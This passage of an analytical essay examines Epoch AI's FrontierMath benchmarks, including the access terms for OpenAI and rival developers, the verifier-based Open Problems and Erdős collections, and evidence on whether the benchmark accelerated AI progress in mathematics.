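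Sevilla's test also sets no limit on how much a benchmark may speed up AI as a side effect. A benchmark that gave the public a little information and brought dangerous AI a year closer would pass, as long as Epoch AI had built it mainly to inform people. Ajeya Cotra had weighed the benefits against the acceleration when she planned to fund AI measurements in 2023, but Sevilla's statement contains no such comparison.

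The test also applies to a project as a whole, while the critics were mostly upset about this project's terms. The public needed FrontierMath scores, but it didn't need OpenAI to have most of the answers. Epoch AI could reply that OpenAI's money paid for the problems, so the public would have got no scores without the deal. That may be true, but Epoch AI had approached several funders before it chose OpenAI, and it hasn't published what the others offered.

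Neutrality helps an organisation that publishes data, since readers would trust its numbers less if it campaigned for faster or slower AI. But Epoch AI still has to choose projects, and giving no weight to whether a project might speed up AI is itself a judgement, which a person who fears advanced AI would reject. The policy does at least apply in both directions, because it would also allow Epoch AI to take on work that slowed AI down.

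### New terms for Open Problems

Tier 4 came out soon after the statement, and OpenAI again had exclusive access to part of it. Sevilla had said in advance that OpenAI would have this access, so it didn't break a promise. The first benchmark under the new rules was FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI released as a pilot in January 2026 with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve.

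Each unsolved problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed answer is right, because nobody has an answer key. This works when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. One pilot problem asks for a polynomial of degree 23 with whole-number coefficients whose roots have the pattern of symmetries called the Mathieu group M₂₃. A computer can quickly check any polynomial, but even a very large search had no realistic chance of finding one that qualifies. Other problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number. No program can check infinitely many cases, so the solver submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on large numbers for which nobody knows a construction.

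The problems and the prompts for AI models are public. Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers and has committed to "grant access uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". A buyer must tell Epoch AI and the mathematician who contributed the problem about any successful solution, and shares the right to publish it with them. People who haven't bought access can email a solution, and Epoch AI will try to run the verifier on it.

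FrontierMath Erdős, a second collection from September 2026, is more open still, since Epoch AI published all of its code. This is how the two compare with what Sevilla promised:

| Promise of June 2025 | Open Problems | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI keeps ownership | Yes, Epoch AI is the sole owner | No outside owner; problems and code are public |
| Companies get equitable access | Any party may buy the verifiers | Anyone can download and run it |
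| Epoch AI names the funders | Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation | The announcement mentions no outside funder |

Epoch AI clearly kept the first two promises. It named the funder of Open Problems from the start, and if it paid for FrontierMath Erdős out of its general budget, there was no separate funder to name. But it tested a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released, and the announcement doesn't explain the terms of access.

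In practice, OpenAI again has access that its competitors lack. It was the only buyer of the verifiers when Epoch AI launched the full version in July 2026, and Epoch AI still listed no other buyer after its update of 16 September. Google and Anthropic can now get the same access if they pay, which they couldn't do with the original FrontierMath. Smaller developers may not be able to afford it, but Epoch AI doesn't list a price.

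The advantage is also smaller than before. OpenAI received written solutions to most of the original problems, but the newer problems were unsolved, so there were no solutions to give it. Some of the verifiers are simple enough that a rival could write its own. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A laptop can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly. In August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, which had not bought the verifiers, reported a solution by three people and the company's Claude model.

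### How Open Problems works as a test

Open Problems is meant to show the hardest kind of problem that AI has solved, and it doesn't produce a percentage score. Once somebody solves a problem, Epoch AI retires it, because the solution becomes public and later models could look it up. Mathematicians sort the problems into four levels. The lowest, "moderately interesting", requires a problem at least ten years old that at least two independent teams have worked on. The highest, "breakthrough", is for a result that the typical mathematician would want to know about even outside their own field.

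This makes it a poor tool for tuning a model, at least at first. In the pilot, Epoch AI gave the problems to GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The models could generally solve easier variants with known answers, but they showed little promise on the real problems and sometimes stopped trying after identifying a problem as open. If every version of a model fails every problem, a developer can't use the results to judge which version is better. FrontierMath was far more useful for that because its problems ranged in difficulty.

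A verifier can also help an AI system search for answers, because the system can generate thousands of candidates for one problem and use the verifier to throw out the bad ones. Epoch AI wrote that it hoped to see "strong attempts" from developers, and it was building a scaffold for long attempts. At the July launch, it planned to copy techniques behind recent AI discoveries and publish any code it thought useful. This helps developers more directly than publishing a score does, but it still passes Sevilla's test because the aim is to find out what models can do.

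By 31 July Epoch AI had expanded the collection to 50 problems and removed two whose verifiers would not reliably recognise a correct solution. One of the two, about how to tell whether a single change can untie a knot, had been the pilot's example of a possible breakthrough. Epoch AI also expects that 10% to 40% of the problems, which would be five to 20 out of 50, can't be solved in the required form. If no object with the right properties exists, a verifier can't confirm that, because it can only check whether a given object has them.

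Deciding who deserved credit for a solution was also difficult. On 11 August, Epoch AI marked the M₂₃ problem as solved by humans, because a co-author said it was practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. A day later it provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI. In September it added a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI but that AI did not solve alone. Epoch AI relies heavily on the authors' account of who did what. When the authors work for an AI company, the company has some influence over whether its result counts as a success for AI.

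### FrontierMath Erdős and OpenAI's 722 papers

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) complained that the most impressive AI mathematics came from inside companies that disclosed little about how they produced it. Adamczewski and Bloom list the gaps, four of them taken from a lecture by Terence Tao. Companies announce successes but not failures, often leave out the cost, and don't make clear how much mathematicians helped. It can be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody had systematically compared different models on the same problems.

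Their benchmark fixes the conditions in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the 68 conjectures from those still open. Besides the $300 limit, each model gets one attempt at each conjecture and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

GPT-6 Astra scored 3% by solving two conjectures, and the other four models solved none. Astra also solved a third, which would have raised its score to 4%, but Epoch AI excluded it because of its cost. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the test, so Epoch AI used those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, which brought the cost of the third solution to $405.

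The excluded result, one of the most striking, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. Powers of two have this property, as in 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 does slightly better because its largest number is 7 instead of 8. The question of how small the largest number can be dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". He conjectured that the largest number in a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, however small a fraction is chosen, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

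Epoch AI then made more attempts with larger budgets, and GPT-6 Astra solved five of the conjectures in all, so Epoch AI was using the model to produce new mathematics as well as testing the model. The attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the scored run. Epoch AI reported the extra solutions separately and said that they did not count towards the score.

On 6 October OpenAI released a much larger set of results from an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the 722 papers fall into 372 groups. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 problems, about 234, were fully solved. OpenAI provided complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372, but the prompts for only ten.

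OpenAI filled one of the gaps on Adamczewski and Bloom's list by stating how many problems it had tried. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. OpenAI tried 4,000 problems and got 372 results, or about one result for every 11 problems. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost roughly $1,000 to $11,000. Adamczewski and Bloom's scored run cost about $10,000 for each conjecture solved, so Epoch AI's small public test and OpenAI's huge private one may have had similar costs per solved problem. However, the problems differ in difficulty, and Epoch AI also required every solution to be in Lean, which can add a great deal of work. An OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture, for example, was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines of code.

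The release also made part of the benchmark less reliable for testing future models. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, and Epoch AI's results page credits OpenAI's release with many of them. Future models may have those solutions in their training data. Epoch AI can leave the solved conjectures out of comparisons to correct for this, but that makes the test smaller. The models it had tested by 29 October had all finished training before anyone published a solution.

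Epoch AI's list probably had little influence on OpenAI's work. The 68 conjectures make up less than 2% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI tried, and all were already on Bloom's public website.

### What the benchmark builders said in 2026

Greg Burnham was more enthusiastic about benchmarks than his colleague Tom Adamczewski. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham called the present almost a "golden age of benchmarking", because there is more to find out about capable models than about weak ones. He thought a benchmark could be worth having even if models saturated it on release day. Adamczewski thought benchmarks might now explain less of what people want to know, but that people would keep using them to compare new models quickly.

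Burnham doubted that the largest companies depend on outside tests. He said they have well-funded internal ones and are surely not "hanging off every word of benchmarks made by little shops like us". If he is right, hard tests are less scarce than the critics believe. But he was guessing about what happens inside the companies, and he was speaking in 2026. OpenAI commissioned an outside test in 2024 and has since paid for the verifiers too.

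Burnham also said something that supports the critics' case. Epoch AI has a test based on chess puzzles, which AI companies presumably have little interest in optimising for. He wanted such a test to stay fairly secret and not too prominent "so that the labs don't focus too much on it". He was worried that the attention would spoil the measurement, while the critics worry that it makes AI more capable, but both assume that developers work harder on whatever a famous benchmark measures.

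Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives a fuller idea of what the organisation wants from its tests. The questions include whether AI can do whole jobs, carry out AI research, and come up with new ideas. Tests of AI research could give early warning of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, so they should appeal to people who worry about acceleration. Other answers, such as how much a model gains from thinking longer, would be useful to developers as well as to the public. None of the nine questions is about how benchmarks themselves affect the pace of AI development.

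### Does it matter that the problems are open?

When a model solves one of the original FrontierMath problems, the result is useful only as a measurement, because the problem's author already knew the answer. A solution to one of the Open Problems is useful in itself, because, as Burnham said on the podcast, each is a problem that some mathematician would really like to see solved. A reader who thought the original benchmark did slightly more harm than good could reasonably conclude that Open Problems does more good than harm.

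Someone who fears advanced AI would probably not be reassured, because they see the danger in the ability itself, and a model that can do original research is closer to that danger than one that can answer exam questions. Epoch AI wants to use Open Problems to notice when AI starts to develop new theory instead of applying known techniques. That would be a valuable warning, but the first system to trigger it would already be able to develop new theory.

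The later benchmarks are easier to defend in one respect, because AI companies could have found similar problems without Epoch AI. Mathematicians wrote the original FrontierMath problems because Epoch AI paid them to. Open problems come from mathematicians' own research, and any company can find thousands of them in the literature. Epoch AI selected the problems, wrote the verifiers and put 18 of the 68 Erdős conjectures into Lean. For the other 50, it used statements from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains.

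## Did AI mathematics speed up because of FrontierMath?

AI did start to improve faster at mathematics, but too early for FrontierMath to have caused it. The speedup began with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released these in September 2024, about two months before Epoch AI released FrontierMath. The benchmark could still have sped up progress afterwards, and comparisons between companies and between subjects give a rough idea of how much.

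### Four measures of progress

For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, researchers looked for a change of pace in four measures:

- the ECI, Epoch AI's general index of capability
- the time horizon calculated by METR, a research group that tests how well AI systems work on their own. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.
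- a mathematics index made for the study
- an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write code for machine-learning tasks

The mathematics index combines results on the hardest level of MATH, a practice version of the AIME, FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 and Tier 4, and contest problems from the website MathArena. Few models have taken all of these, and the tests differ greatly in difficulty, so the researchers needed a common scale. They assumed that the probability of a model answering a question correctly is

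σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 88% for a model two units above the difficulty and 12% for one two units below. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

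Using this index to judge FrontierMath's influence is partly circular, because the index includes FrontierMath. Tuning on the benchmark would raise a model's index score by more than its mathematics improved. The problem is worse for recent models, because the strongest have saturated the AIME and the index can separate them only by FrontierMath and the hardest contest problems. The errors in v1 probably distorted the index less, since a faulty problem that no model gets right looks like a very hard one.

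The general index has the same weakness to a smaller degree. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests, and four of them are the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath's two parts. If a model has scores on both versions, only the corrected score counts.

### Did the pace change?

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. They judged each curve by how well it predicted results that hadn't been used to fit it. For mathematics, they first fitted each curve to the results of models released up to September 2024 and checked its predictions for the next six months. Then they added the next model and repeated the process.

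On three of the four measures, including mathematics, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast.

WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted its data best. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such conditions. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to see.

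Epoch AI says its ranking of the curves is approximate, not a formal statistical test. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two lines, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain. The study also gives no date for a break in the mathematics trend, because the two lines separate models by type, not release date.

### What came first?

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the best scores on the general index, the ECI, from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit had the bend on 8 April 2024, when progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% range for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The same method put the bend in METR's time horizon in October 2024.

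There is some reason to doubt the exact date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded and helped to write, also found an acceleration in April 2024. But its method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when tested on synthetic data with perfectly steady progress.

April is also five months before the first reasoning models came out. This may be because the fitted line can change slope but can't jump. If scores jumped in September 2024, the best-fitting line may have to bend upward before then.

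Both dates are too early for FrontierMath to have caused the speed-up. Work on the benchmark began around September 2024, by meemi's estimate. OpenAI released o1-preview that month and reported o1's large gain on the AIME, so the jump in mathematics had already happened.

Companies without FrontierMath's solutions soon made much the same jump. On the practice AIME, Epoch AI lists these scores:

| Model | Released | Practice AIME |
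|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 8% |
| OpenAI's o1 | December 2024 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 58% |

DeepSeek released R1 less than three months after FrontierMath came out and had never seen the answers, so it can't have built much of the model around the test.

Timing is much less informative about progress after FrontierMath's release. Reasoning models had existed for only about two months when Epoch AI released the benchmark, so there is almost no earlier data for estimating how fast they would have improved without it. If FrontierMath made OpenAI's researchers 10% more productive from 2025 onwards, the steeper trend line already includes that gain.

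The general index shows no sign of a second acceleration, which a large effect from FrontierMath might have caused. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had improved by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Each of the 13 record-setting reasoning models was within about 2 points of a straight line. GPT-6 Astra, released after that analysis, scored 166, which also falls on the line.

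A later model has reached 173, several points above the line, but by then the best models had solved almost all of FrontierMath and could hardly have gained from it. Epoch AI hasn't published the same update for mathematics alone, where a second bend would be stronger evidence.

### Did the company with the answers gain more?

Only OpenAI had most of the solutions. If the solutions helped a lot, OpenAI's models should have become unusually good at mathematics after 2024, relative to their other abilities.

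The Math-ECI is suited to this comparison. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the measure keeps each benchmark's difficulty from the general ECI, then re-estimates a model's ability from its mathematics scores alone. A model with a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

At first sight, the results are consistent with FrontierMath having sped up AI mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) describes a weakness in mathematics that persisted until the Claude models of early 2026, when it nearly disappeared. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's Math-ECI was 4 points above its general score.

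But the two companies' models seem to have differed in this way before FrontierMath existed. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for the combinations of test scores that best explain the differences between models. One combination, which he took to be general ability, accounted for about half of the variation. The next was high for models that were good at operating computers but poor at vision and FrontierMath Tier 4, a pattern that a colleague identified as Claude's.

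The five models that scored highest on this second combination were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Two of those Claude models and two of those OpenAI models came out between June and October 2024, before FrontierMath did. This is only modest evidence about mathematics, because the pattern was borderline significant, vision counted for more in it than mathematics did, and Burnham had to estimate missing scores from similar models.

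When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it wrote that it had "optimized somewhat less for math and computer science competition problems" and had shifted its focus towards real-world tasks. That decision would have left Claude behind in mathematics even without FrontierMath.

Anthropic then caught up while OpenAI still had exclusive access. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, only months before Claude Fable 5 took the lead.

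GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score is 4 points higher than its general score, which equals about three and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. If OpenAI's models would otherwise have been equally good at mathematics and everything else, then all of OpenAI's extra effort on mathematics, including anything it learned from FrontierMath, put Astra's mathematics three or four months ahead. The benchmark's effect could be larger if the models would otherwise have been worse at mathematics than at other things, or if it also improved their other skills.

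Comparing developers can only detect an advantage that one had over the rest. If FrontierMath's fame made every developer work harder on mathematics, they would all have improved, and the gaps between them would have stayed the same.

### Did mathematics pull away from software?

An effect shared by all the companies might still show up as mathematics improving faster than other skills. The Math-ECI cannot be used to test this, because Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in both the mathematics index and the software index. Both indexes therefore rise by exactly 20 points between those models, however fast each skill improved.

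METR's time horizon works better because it measures every field in minutes of human work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated it for nine existing benchmarks. The horizon was doubling about every three months on the practice AIME and about every four on METR's own software tasks. On science questions and competitive programming, it was doubling every two to six months. It grew at a similar rate on tests of operating a computer by looking at the screen, though models managed only very short tasks there. Growth was slower for Tesla's driving software, whose horizon doubled in about 20 months.

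This comparison avoids the circularity of Epoch AI's mathematics index because METR hadn't included FrontierMath, though it listed the benchmark as one to try later. If the difference between mathematics and software was real, it was substantial, since a horizon that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, compared with 8-fold if it doubles every four months. But METR warned that individual results were noisy. It had no timings of people solving AIME problems, so it estimated how test-takers should divide the three-hour exam among its 15 questions.

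AI progress on software had sped up as well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the length of the tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. A set of mathematics problems is unlikely to have directly caused that speedup. The simplest explanation is that the same change in training sped up progress in both subjects, and FrontierMath had at most a small extra effect on mathematics.

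This reasoning assumes that mathematics and software are fairly separate skills. Burnham describes two possible worlds, which he calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep world, one underlying ability governs every task, so a developer that improves it gets a model that is better at all of them. In the contingent world, a developer has to work on each skill separately, and models improve at all of them only because customers want them to.

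In the deep world, a benchmark that helped OpenAI train better reasoning would have sped up progress in software as well as math, so comparing the two would hide the benchmark's effect. Burnham took the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, where the comparison is fair.

FrontierMath scores correlate strongly with METR's time horizons, but this doesn't show whether AI mathematics sped up because of FrontierMath. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, so two tests that cover a long period will correlate even if they measure separate skills.

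### What else could explain it?

There are at least four other explanations for fast progress in mathematics, and some of them lead to different expectations from the benchmark explanation:

| Explanation | What we should see | Difference from the benchmark explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on answers a program can check | Faster progress in mathematics and code from the first reasoning models on, at every company that uses the method | It starts earlier and includes code |
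| More computing power and more efficient training | Gains in nearly every field | Mathematics has no special lead |
| Olympiad contests | Extra effort on mathematics at the companies that compete | Full proofs improve, as well as numerical answers |
| Commercial aims | Each company does best at what its customers pay for | Companies specialise differently, whoever has the benchmark |

In reinforcement learning of this kind, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. This explanation best fits when progress sped up and in which subjects. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check automatically and where companies have explicitly tried to improve their models.

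FrontierMath could have contributed to the speed-up even if reinforcement learning caused it. A developer has to choose between different ways of doing this training, and OpenAI could have used FrontierMath scores to help it choose.

Computing power explains the general rise better than the sudden change in 2024. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold each year, but the estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold. The largest companies have also been buying more computing power. Steady gains like these would improve every skill without a jump. However, the computing power that models use while answering rose suddenly with reasoning models, which use much more of it.

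The effect of olympiads is the hardest to separate from that of FrontierMath. Olympiads also gave companies a public result to compete for, and preparing for them takes similar knowledge. But training for olympiads should have made models better at proofs, which a company aiming only at FrontierMath didn't need. Models were poor at proofs in early 2025 and much better by mid-2026. Olympiads or some other interest in proofs must therefore have played a part, but this doesn't show how much FrontierMath added.

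Commercial aims explain Anthropic's early weakness in mathematics well, since the company said publicly that it was focusing on practical work. Its later success on FrontierMath is harder to explain this way, unless its customers had begun to want mathematics too.

Progress also continued after FrontierMath had little left to measure. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the increase may come from authors being more willing to admit they used AI. OpenAI's 722 papers followed in October.

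### How large an effect could be hidden?

FrontierMath did not start the acceleration, and rivals' results show that a company could improve just as quickly without the benchmark's answers. FrontierMath's fame is also unlikely to have brought AI mathematics forward by a year across the industry. If it had, mathematics should have pulled far ahead of software, unless the benefits spread to software too.

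A gain of a few weeks would be too small to show up in any of these comparisons. At 14 points a year, four weeks of progress adds 1.1 points on the general index. Epoch AI's 90% range for a single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, is 4.2 points wide, or more than three months of progress. The Math-ECI should be even less certain because it draws on fewer tests.
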